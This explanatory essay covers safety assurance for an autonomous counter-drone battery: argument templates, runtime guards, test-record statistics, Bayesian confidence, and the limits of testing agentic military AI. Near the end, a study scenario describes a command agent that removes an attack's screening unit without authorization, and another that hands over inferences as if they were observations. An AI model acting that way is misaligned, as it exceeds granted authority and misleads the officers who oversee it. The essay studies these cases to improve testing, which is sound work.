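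One response is to argue from how the team made the classifier. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages. The team defines the component's role in the system, sets its safety requirements, and assembles evidence about the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a piece of GSN argument for the system's safety case. For the battery, the hazard "fires at a crewed aircraft" might become the requirement "recognises a helicopter at three kilometres, from any angle, in light rain". The team would then have to show that the training data include helicopters from all angles and in light rain, and verify the classifier on separate data. This makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't show what the network will do with an object unlike any in the data.

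The other response is to make safety depend less on the classifier. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use both responses in argument templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. They support it by arguing that the safety requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, that the system meets them when it enters use, and that it will continue to meet them. For a trained sensor, they combine evidence from development and trials, and add a safety monitor around it.

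The monitor contains guards, which are simpler checks that trigger a recovery action. An environment guard on the battery could stop automatic fire when fog comes in. A health guard could alter the camera image slightly and check whether the classifier's output changes, which would suggest that the output is unstable. A behaviour guard could reject the classification "drone" for an object moving at 400 kilometres per hour. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards so that engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. They admit that a guard may miss an error if the wrong output is within the permitted range, and that a guard that triggers too readily can make the wider system unsafe.

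The templates only partly fit the battery. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone with passive defences, and assumed little conflict between safety and operational needs. An autonomous vehicle that loses its sensors can usually slow down and stop, but a battery that stops firing leaves the parked aircraft exposed, so the safety of a shutdown depends on the airfield's other defences. The templates also omit the ethics and law of autonomous weapons, and leave the role of human operators to later work. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 depended largely on the crews, so the operator-control branch needs an argument from another source.

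### What each kind of evidence can support

Requirements and hazard analysis determine what everyone else working on the assurance case looks for. They can support a claim that competent people searched for dangers by a recognised method, but they can't prove that the list of dangers is complete. The likelihood of a machine-learning failure is hard to estimate in advance, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case if necessary.

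A report on training-data coverage is more useful for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out. If only 12 of 4,000 helicopter images come from night flights, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the night-time claim. If 2,000 do, she knows that the software had a chance to learn what helicopters look like at night, but it might still have learned to recognise them by the hangar in the background. Scores on general-purpose image collections are weaker evidence still, because those images are unlikely to resemble the airfield.

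Simulation lets engineers repeat a scene exactly, change one thing at a time, and stage near-collisions that would be too dangerous to fly. It can expose errors cheaply and early. But the results hold for the simulated world, where a gull's radar return may look nothing like a real one. Engineers can also run the battery's actual computer on simulated inputs, which gives better evidence about timing and hardware but no better evidence about how the system handles radar returns from real gulls.

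Live trials test real sensors in real conditions, where events occur that planners did not anticipate. A single bad result can refute a claim, but the support from good results is statistical and limited by their number and the conditions of the trials. Trials are also hard to repeat, and when something goes wrong it can be hard to tell which part failed.

A formal proof covers every input that its assumptions permit, which no programme of tests can do. It suits the boundary code because engineers can define "inside the area" exactly, whereas nobody can define what a helicopter looks like that precisely. Engineers may be able to prove something narrower about a classifier, such as that its label stays the same when an image changes very slightly, but that label may still be wrong.

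Runtime monitors limit the harm from a classifier's wrong answers but do not make the classifier more accurate, so evidence about them supports a claim about the whole battery rather than the classifier. Monitors and duplicate sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if each of five independent sensors finds 90 per cent of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1 per cent. But if all five were trained on data that contained no paragliders, they may all miss the same paraglider, and then the majority vote will miss it too.

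Field records come from actual use, but they may provide little evidence about rare accidents. In an example from the templates, self-driving cars cover 1.4 million miles and drivers take over 110 times. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that such a record might support a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. They put the rate for conventional cars in the United States at about two per million miles. The limit is probably so loose because it treats every takeover as a crash that might have happened. A tighter limit would need evidence about which takeovers prevented a crash.

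### How much a piece of evidence weighs

Evidence usually supports a claim in two steps. The first establishes something measured, for example that the battery labelled 2,940 of 3,000 tracks correctly. The second infers something useful to the reviewer, in this case that the battery will label tracks correctly at the airfield. Bloomfield and Rushby ask writers to state these as separate claims so that reviewers can challenge the inference from one to the other.

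They also want evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. In an earlier paper, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a popular measure of this. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, then

weight = [P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)] ÷ [P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false)]

where P stands for probability. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near zero means that the evidence hardly discriminates between the claim and its opposite.

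Two trials test the claim that the battery fires only at targets inside its boundary. In the first, 40 drones fly straight at the runway and the battery destroys them all inside the area. A working battery would almost certainly do this (say 0.99), but one with a broken boundary check probably would too (say 0.90), because all the targets came well inside. The weight is 0.09 ÷ 1.89, or about 0.05. In the second, 40 drones hover just outside the line and the battery holds its fire. The chance of that with a broken check might be 0.10, so the weight is 0.89 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.82, for the same number of flights.

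Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend calculating such figures, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. Just asking the question can improve a claim. In their example, a report states that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so they change the claim to N successes in a row and no other failures.

### Working one defeater through

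A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an item of evidence or a step in the argument may be wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the writers of a case to look for defeaters as they write, because people building a case tend to notice whatever confirms it.

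Suppose an engineer on the battery's team reads the flight logs and finds that all 200 crewed aircraft in the trials had their transponders switched on. She attaches a defeater to the classification subclaim, noting that the software may have recognised the aircraft by their transponder replies. If so, the trials are not evidence of how it would classify an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The Tornado that a Patriot battery destroyed in 2003 had a similar fault in its identification equipment. So far the defeater is undercutting, because nobody knows whether the software would misclassify such an aircraft.

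The testers fly 60 more passes with the transponders off, and the software labels the aircraft a hostile drone in five of them. These five errors are direct evidence against the subclaim, so the team now has a rebutting defeater.

Retraining might reduce the errors, but the team would then have to make the same kind of argument about another network that nobody fully understands. The engineers instead add a guard written in ordinary code. A laser measures each target, and the guard blocks automatic fire at anything more than two metres across. When the testers repeat the 60 passes, the guard correctly classifies every aircraft as too large to engage.

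The team now changes the classification subclaim to cover the classifier and the guard together. It adds a subclaim that the guard works, and a side-claim that the guard doesn't fail for the same reasons as the classifier. The side-claim would have been hard to defend if the guard had taken its measurements from the same radar. The team also narrows the top claim to hostile drones up to two metres across, and an operator has to approve any shot at a larger one. The objection and its answer stay in the case so that a later reader with the same worry doesn't have to work through it again.

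### A doubt that stays open

Some defeaters are valid and nobody can remove them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults. Its designers may have good reasons to think that tolerating two is enough for any expected mission, but a third could still occur. In such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby want the team to acknowledge the defeater, estimate how likely and serious the outcome would be, and record whether the risk is acceptable.

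The battery's classifier and guard might both be wrong about the same aircraft. A light aircraft flying straight at the battery presents a fuselage little more than a metre wide, and in drizzle its thin wings may reflect too little laser light for the guard to measure them. If the classifier also mistakes the aircraft for a drone, the battery will fire. Testing this properly might take hundreds of head-on flights in drizzle, and the team has completed eleven.

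The team therefore declares the doubt and estimates the risk. A light aircraft strays into the area on one night in 200. On one in 50 of those nights it approaches head-on in drizzle, and both safeguards then fail together one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives one shot at a light aircraft every 100,000 nights at one airfield, or every 1,000 nights across 100 airfields. The one-in-ten failure rate is little better than a guess. If the safeguards fail half the time, the rate across 100 airfields rises to one shot every 200 nights.

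An official might reasonably accept this where the airspace is closed to civil traffic, and elsewhere require an operator to approve every shot in drizzle. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its authors have dealt with all reasonable objections and no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Other doubts can remain, provided that people have examined and consciously accepted them. A case with the drizzle problem would meet that standard only if the official's decision already allowed for the higher estimate.

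### Soundness before probability

A case can contain two kinds of probability. One is a rate within the claim, such as "once in 10,000 nights". The other is a level of confidence in the claim, such as "we are 95 per cent sure of that". Few people object to stating a rate when testers have the data for it, but people disagree about using probability to express confidence.

Some researchers want to quantify confidence throughout the case. They assign a probability to each item of evidence and use methods such as Bayesian belief networks, which represent how facts make one another more or less likely, to calculate a probability for the top claim. They then treat that probability as the verdict on the case. This gives an official who has to accept a residual risk the quantity they want, whereas a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the evidence was ample or barely sufficient. Quantifying confidence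 also shows how doubts add up. If a team is 95 per cent sure of each of five independent subclaims, and the top claim needs all five, the team can be only about 77 per cent sure of the top claim (0.95⁵). To be 95 per cent sure of the top claim, it would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each subclaim.

Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate such figures only after judging the argument sound. In a sound argument, the evidence is strong enough for reviewers to accept what it supports, and each step above the evidence is deductive as far as possible, meaning that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. Many existing cases use inductive steps, in which the subclaims only make the claim likely. They think every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, which the writer should either remove or state explicitly. Once a case is sound, they use probabilities mainly to see where more effort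 would help and to decide how much assurance a less critical system needs.

Some evidence suggests that methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance case are unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 such proposals and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposals' own examples. Rushby, who describes himself as fairly optimistic about probabilistic methods, adds that credible probabilities are hard to find for many items of evidence, and that a calculation from evidence alone ignores the reasons in the argument.

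Requiring soundness first is difficult because the battery's decomposition is deductive only if the list of hazards is complete, and nobody can prove that it is. Completeness becomes a side-claim, so a reviewer can at least see that it is in doubt. In 2015 Rushby called the demand for deductive steps radical and said it remained to be seen whether it was feasible in practice.

For the battery, the soundness of the argument should still come first. The calculation that produced 77 per cent used five subclaims and had no term for falling debris, so the result would have been the same if nobody had thought of debris. But the official can't accept the drizzle risk without an estimate, so the argument needs numbers once it is sound.

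### An American version for defence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process of this kind for the US Department of Defense. Most of the team work in the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. Every system gets the same top-level claim: when used within its set limits, it will do what it is meant to do and create no unacceptable risks, from design to disposal. The claim covers effectiveness as well as safety, so a battery that never fired would not meet it, even if it was safe.

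The framework is partly a response to how the department divides its reviews. Safety, cybersecurity, legal and performance specialists each have their own vocabulary and criteria, and a system can pass every review with a weakness that none of them covers. A security team might try to break into the battery's network while a safety board examines its launcher, without either checking whether an enemy could paint a drone with a pattern that makes the classifier label it a bird. With a single case under one top claim, all the specialists can bring their findings together. Kapusta and colleagues also expect this approach to save time, because developers could reuse existing test reports instead of producing a slightly different version for each office.

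The process has three phases. In the first, the team describes the system and its mission, writes the claims, and decides what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. In the second, it runs assessments, fixes the problems they expose, checks the fixes, and repeats this until the responsible people accept the case. The third lasts as long as the system is in use and includes monitoring, handling incidents, and reassessing the system after major changes.

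Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of risk or performance, prescribe no method of assessment and assign no roles. They say that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process. Unlike Bloomfield and Rushby, they don't require deductive steps. Developers set the criteria by which others will express their confidence, and a system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. The protection this offers therefore depends heavily on who those people are. A programme under pressure to deliver could complete every step with a weak argument and reviewers who were inclined to accept it.

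## How much a test record can prove

Suppose the battery has handled 300 non-hostile tracks (birds, friendly drones and crewed aircraft) in trials without wrongly engaging any of them. A very safe battery would produce this record, but a mediocre one might too, with some luck. A short calculation shows how high the rate of wrongful engagement would have to be before luck stopped being a believable explanation.

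### The bound from a clean record

Let *p* be the probability that the battery wrongly engages a non-hostile track. It handles one track correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tracks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 100, the battery would get through 300 tracks without an error only 4.9 per cent of the time. By convention, testers exclude a value of *p* at 95 per cent confidence if a system that bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of clean trials they need:

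*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and excluding 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The battery's 300 tracks therefore exclude any rate above about 1 per cent. The same reasoning works for distance or time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the version in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, under which a car would have to drive about 3,000 kilometres without a hazardous event to exclude a rate of one per 1,000 kilometres.

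If one of 299 trials ends in a wrongful engagement, testers can exclude only rates above 1.6 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. To exclude rates above 1 per cent, they need 473 trials in total, with no second failure. They also have to count every attempt at the test. A battery that fails on 1 track in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-trial test, so a supplier who could repeat the test and report only the last run would probably pass within 14 attempts.

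*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent confidence figure describes how severely the test challenges a bad system. It is not the probability that the battery is good enough or that any one alarm is correct.

A bound of 1 per cent is also far too weak to support the claim in the battery's assurance case, which is at most one shot at a crewed aircraft in 10,000 nights. Even if all 300 tracks had been crewed aircraft, an airfield with 310 such passes in 180 nights could expect a wrongful shot about every two months at the highest failure rate consistent with the trials. Meeting the claim at that airfield would require a failure rate of about 1 in 17,000 passes, and demonstrating that rate by trials alone would take roughly 52,000 passes without a failure.

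### Trials that resemble one another

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent, but failures often cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Failures in the battery's trials might cluster by site, because runs at one site share hills, weather and gulls.

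Suppose the 300 tracks came from ten sites, with 30 runs at each. Correlation measures how closely the outcomes of two runs at the same site go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Survey statisticians correct for it with a "design effect", which is 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation, where *m* is the number of runs per site. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9. Dividing 300 by 3.9 leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 3.8 per cent. This is an approximation, but it shows where extra trials would help:

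| Clean trials | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of 300 sites | 1 | 300 | 1.0 per cent |
| 3 at each of 100 sites | 1.2 | 250 | 1.2 per cent |
| 30 at each of 10 sites | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8 per cent |
| 300 at each of 10 sites | 30.9 | 97 | 3.0 per cent |

Ten times as many runs at the same ten sites barely improve the bound, whereas spreading the original 300 over 100 sites nearly restores it. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, because every outcome is the same. They have to assume a value, perhaps based on earlier trials in which similar systems failed.

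A clean test record is most likely to mislead when the tests are almost copies of each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that a system with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 can then have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many there are. They also calculated how confident an assessor could be in a system if she allowed a 5 per cent chance that successes cluster. On the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, her confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate, because an extremely long clean run starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. Salako and Zhao advise ruling out those explanations, which is more useful than running more similar tests.

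### Testing what the battery will meet

The trials must also represent the conditions of use. Software engineers describe these conditions with an operational profile, which lists the situations a system will meet and how often it will meet each one. If testers pick situations at random from the profile, the zero-failure bound applies to the system in service. Picking the situations they think are hardest may reveal more faults, but the proportion of failures then no longer estimates the failure rate in service.

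Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare chosen scenarios with random driving as ways to test self-driving cars. They find that neither is always better, even for improving safety. Chosen scenarios work better when a fault affects only a situation that random driving would seldom reach. But testers who choose scenarios can spend most of their effort on faults that hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

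The light aircraft approaching head-on in drizzle is one such rare situation. The team expects it on one night in 10,000, so testers have to stage it. Even if all eleven flights so far were clean, they would rule out only failure rates above 24 per cent. The team's guess of a one-in-ten failure rate could easily be right or too low, and ruling it out would take 29 clean flights.

Testers can combine results from staged and ordinary trials into an overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation arises, then adding the results. They need good figures for those frequencies, which an airfield may not have for drizzle or gliders. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a method for measuring how closely a set of test scenarios matches the expected conditions. The method gives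 a range rather than a single score because data on those conditions are limited.

An enemy causes a deeper problem by deliberately changing how often each situation occurs. Suppose the battery fires at a friendly helicopter whenever a small drone flies directly beneath it. In ordinary traffic this might happen once in 100,000 tracks, and no affordable series of random trials would reveal it. An enemy who discovered the weakness could exploit it every night, and the failure rate in those engagements would be close to 100 per cent. The force can hire a team to look for such weaknesses. If the team finds none in a month, that is some evidence that they are hard to find, but it doesn't give a value of *n* for the formula.

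All the trials must also test the same system. If engineers correct a fault after the 200th trial, the first 200 trials tested a different battery, and the strict approach is to restart the count.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Suppose the software orders a shot at a paraglider and the operator stops it. A tester who scores outcomes records a success because nobody was hurt. The test is a failure if the claim is about the software alone, but a success if the claim covers the software and operator together, though it is little evidence of how a tired operator would perform. Missed errors also raise the bound on the error rate. If testers notice only half of all wrongful decisions, the 300 clean tracks exclude only rates above about 2 per cent.

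Some decisions are hard to score even afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened otherwise. That reconstruction depends on a model and may not settle the question. Salako and Muhammad want analysts to apply the scoring rule independently of the monitor's output.

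They also found that it matters whether a record distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers. An assessor who reaches 95 per cent confidence after a long clean run, and then sees one failure, needs more clean trials to regain that confidence. In one of their cases, the failure comes after about 900 billion clean classifications, and an assessor who knows its type needs about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as the same method requires when the record shows only that a failure occurred. With weaker prior knowledge about each type of error, no number of clean trials is enough. A good system might almost never make one kind of error, so seeing that kind is strong evidence that the system is not good. Leaving out the type of failure can therefore make an assessment too optimistic, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious.

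### Checking a simulator against live trials

Simulation can supply the thousands of runs that a test range can't, but a clean simulated record bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. Applying that bound to the airfield requires evidence that the failure rate there is close to the simulated one.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a live estimate into three parts. Two are sampling errors, one in each set of trials, and both shrink as trials accumulate. The third is the simulator's bias, which remains until engineers improve the simulator. In an invented example, they count 17 near misses in 500 live scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They require 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but their confidence is only 83 per cent. Doubling the simulated runs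 raises it to 91 per cent. The simulator passes only after they improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 per cent).

They then run the approved simulator 50,000 times and obtain a 95 per cent interval of 2.69 to 2.98 per cent. That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The live trials alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8 to 5 per cent, and a tolerance of two percentage points is large when the rate is about 3 per cent.

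This check is least useful for very safe systems. If wrongful engagements are rare, 300 live tracks will usually contain none, and a simulator that never produces one will agree with them perfectly, however unrealistic it is. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and of its development.

Another method uses live trials to correct the simulator's results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran robot-arm tasks both live and in simulation, matching each live trial with a simulated copy. They used the average difference within the pairs to estimate the simulator's bias, then added it to the average from a much larger set of simulated runs. For example, if the battery classified 48 of 50 tracks correctly in simulation and 45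 of the same 50 live, testers would subtract six percentage points from its score in the large simulation. The method needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer live trials for a similar degree of certainty, but gave no benefit when the simulator differed too much from reality. The reduction is modest because the correction depends on the small number of live trials.

### Failure rates too low to test

Testing alone can demonstrate moderately low failure rates. Assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system meets this target requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, which engineers can run in a simulated plant.

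A test record can't demonstrate the failure rates that civil aviation requires. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that supporting a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century. They add that *n* hours without failure, with no other information, give only about a 50 per cent chance of another *n* hours without failure. The 50 per cent figure follows from treating every failure rate as equally likely at the start, which makes the chance of *n* more failure-free trials (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1).

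Airliners nevertheless enter service, and their record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to the confidence engineers already have from the design and its verification. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that the software has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure can support an expectation of about ten times as many. The authorities also don't need confidence in the aircraft's whole working life on the first day. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the more than 62 million flights the Airbus A320 series had made by then. The test flights need to support only the first six months with a small fleet. Those months provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

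A force could introduce the battery in the same way, starting at a few airfields with closed airspace. But only nights when the battery switched to automatic fire would count towards the next step.

### Combining design evidence with a test record

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a system like the battery, and when testing produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's details. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000". The result is the lowest confidence in the claim that any prior consistent with that statement would give after testing.

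Suppose the battery's team wants to claim that the rate of wrongful engagement is at most 1 in 1,000 tracks. It has 300 clean tracks, far fewer than the 3,000 the ordinary calculation requires. But engineers have verified the laser guard, and similar guards have worked well elsewhere. The reviewers derive the 90 per cent statement above from this evidence. For a clean record, the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement gives probability 0.9 to a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and probability 0.1 to a rate barely above 1 in 1,000, where a bad battery is hardest to expose.

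The first kind of battery would produce 300 clean tracks with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 0.970, and the second with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.741. The confidence in the claim is then

(0.9 × 0.970) ÷ (0.9 × 0.970 + 0.1 × 0.741) = 0.92

or 92 per cent. The same calculation with weaker starting beliefs gives very different results:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in the claim after 300 clean tracks | Clean tracks needed for 95 per cent |
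|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 92 per cent | 830 |
| 50 per cent | 57 per cent | 3,270 |
| 10 per cent | 13 per cent | 5,710 |

The worst-case prior depends on the measure being calculated. Zhao and colleagues (2020) show that reusing the worst-case prior for one measure to calculate another gives answers that are too optimistic. For example, a commander planning a 90-night deployment might want to know the chance of no failure in that time. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst-case prior for that measure separately in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

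The method can also give partial credit for trials in other conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer, when assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The 1,000 clean winter scenarios in their example replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A desert test record would probably deserve similarly limited credit at a coastal airfield, even if its reviewers were fairly sure that the coast was no harder.

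The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the battery's best case, the reviewers started at 90 per cent and the trials added only two percentage points. The 2020 paper shows the same effect on a larger scale. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if she starts 10 per cent confident. A programme office in a hurry would therefore have a strong incentive to claim 90 per cent confidence at the start.

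Defenders can reply that the ordinary calculation avoids this problem only by ignoring the design evidence, and that others can at least challenge a written prior. The method also has a built-in limit, because with only the 90 per cent statement to start from, no number of clean tracks can support a claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000. Engineers still need a good prior. They may be able to justify one for the guard, but they have much less evidence to support one for the trained classifier, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call finding suitable priors for self-driving cars an open problem.

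A reviewer should therefore ask for the whole table, not just its most favourable row. If she would approve the battery at 90 per cent prior confidence but refuse it at 50, the decision depends on the design evidence, and she should examine that evidence before asking for another hundred flights.

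## How evidence goes out of date

The 300 clean tracks are evidence about the battery as it was during the trials. Six months later, the airfield's battery may have new software and a different camera, and the enemy may have new drones. The test report would still be accurate, but only about the earlier system and situation.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through machines, ties every claim of trustworthiness to one configuration, task and environment. It warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. A well-supported claim can also lapse while the system is in use if calibration, communications or the behaviour of the people around it changes.

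### Declared and undeclared changes

A declared change is one that someone enters in the system's configuration record. When engineers install a new software version, for example, they record it, and the entry prompts the new tests that American policy requires. An undeclared change alters what the system does or what it encounters but leaves the record the same, so nothing prompts new tests.

Even when a change is declared, engineers may struggle to decide how much to retest. With hand-written code, they can often trace which functions an update affects and repeat only those tests. But retraining the battery's classifier to recognise one new drone may change how it responds to everything, including helicopters. The team can easily run the old recorded tracks through the new network and compare the labels, but this won't test its response to objects missing from the recordings.

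| Change at the airfield | Does the configuration record show it? | Evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the classifier on a new type of drone | Yes, as a new software version | All classification results, including those for helicopters |
| Technicians fit a newer model of camera | Yes, unless they log it as a routine repair | Results at dusk and in fog |
| The laser that measures targets drifts out of calibration | No | Tests of the guard that blocks fire at large objects |
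| The software remembers regular visitors and treats similar tracks as harmless | No | Every trial that began with an empty memory |
| A gliding club starts flying nearby | No | The assumption that friendly aircraft carry transponders |
| The enemy starts flying drones beneath friendly helicopters | No | The failure rate calculated for ordinary traffic |

Stored memory would be a minor feature of the battery, but it is central to many agentic systems. These systems use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools, memory and sometimes other agents. The US military is now buying them for its headquarters. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a network of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent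 Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network launched on 25 June 2026 and will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

According to the Department of War, commanders remain in charge of every decision. In its release, the department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and delivery on "aggressive timelines". The release doesn't specify any tests or pass marks, and the department's 2024 testing manual excludes generative AI, so it isn't clear what rigorous testing would involve.

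### The command-and-control study

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite that promise and ask how much confidence current test methods can justify. Command and control means directing forces, which includes building a picture of the situation, planning, and allocating units. The team screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen experts.

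They then worked out what these methods take for granted about the system under test. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them:

| Group | What test methods assume | What an agentic system does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Works out new actions as it goes |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Chooses which sources to query |
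| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed before deployment | Connects to more of them in service |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Builds each step on the last, so early differences spread |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Changes its behaviour as its memory fills, with no new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
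| Composability | Parts behave together as they did alone | Feeds one agent's freshly written output to another |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Acts quickly, opaquely and through other agents |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of an assurance case for an autonomous military system is the argument connecting the test results to the claim. The claim may be clear and the results genuine, but the reasons for expecting the fielded system to behave like the tested one no longer hold. A programme could therefore complete every required test and still have no good grounds for its claim.

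They inferred this from descriptions of test methods and of agentic systems, without testing a system themselves. They also relied mostly on public documents, so classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps. For stored memory, though, the conclusion follows almost by definition, since a procedure that retests only after a declared change can't catch an undeclared one.

### The watch officer and the missing screen

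In one of the study's scenarios, a system maintains the shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It combines reports from radar, aircraft and underwater sensors, decides which source to query next, and keeps its memory when one watch officer relieves another.

Suppose the system loses track of a trawler behind an island at 01:00. At 01:40 it detects a ship on the far side and infers that the ship is the same trawler. The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees one continuous track labelled "trawler", although no sensor has identified the ship detected at 01:40.

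According to the study, the system hands over its observations and inferences without marking which is which, so the new officer can't judge how far to rely on the picture. The inferences also affect what the system does next. If it has wrongly classed a ship as harmless, it might not request an aircraft to look at the ship, and then nobody collects the observation that would correct the mistake.

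Testers who began each trial with an empty memory would not have seen this. The force could freeze the memory to keep the system as it was in the tests, but then the relieving officer would inherit no picture of the situation, which defeats the purpose of the system. Because the software version has not changed, nobody schedules a retest. It would help if the system stored the source of each item when writing it to memory, so that the display could show "inferred at 01:40". Richard and colleagues report that systems seldom do this.

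A test can miss a dangerous decision even before anything changes. In another scenario, a system tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes how to reassign them. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while another, an hour before the main attack begins, removes the screening unit that guards it against surprise.

Testers often save effort by grouping cases they expect a system to handle alike and trying one from each group. Both proposals reassign a unit, so testers might try the maintenance move, find it sensible and count the whole group as covered. They could divide the group more finely, for instance by separating units with a role in an imminent attack. But they would have to think of every distinction that matters, and nobody can list all the combinations of units, timings and plans.

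In the study, the system could remove an attack's protection because its tools allowed it, although no commander had authorized it to do so. Testers therefore need to know which moves need approval, and from whom, before they can judge whether the system decides well.

### Narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues find no support in the published record for broad claims about how a whole agentic system behaves. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods for testing them mature.

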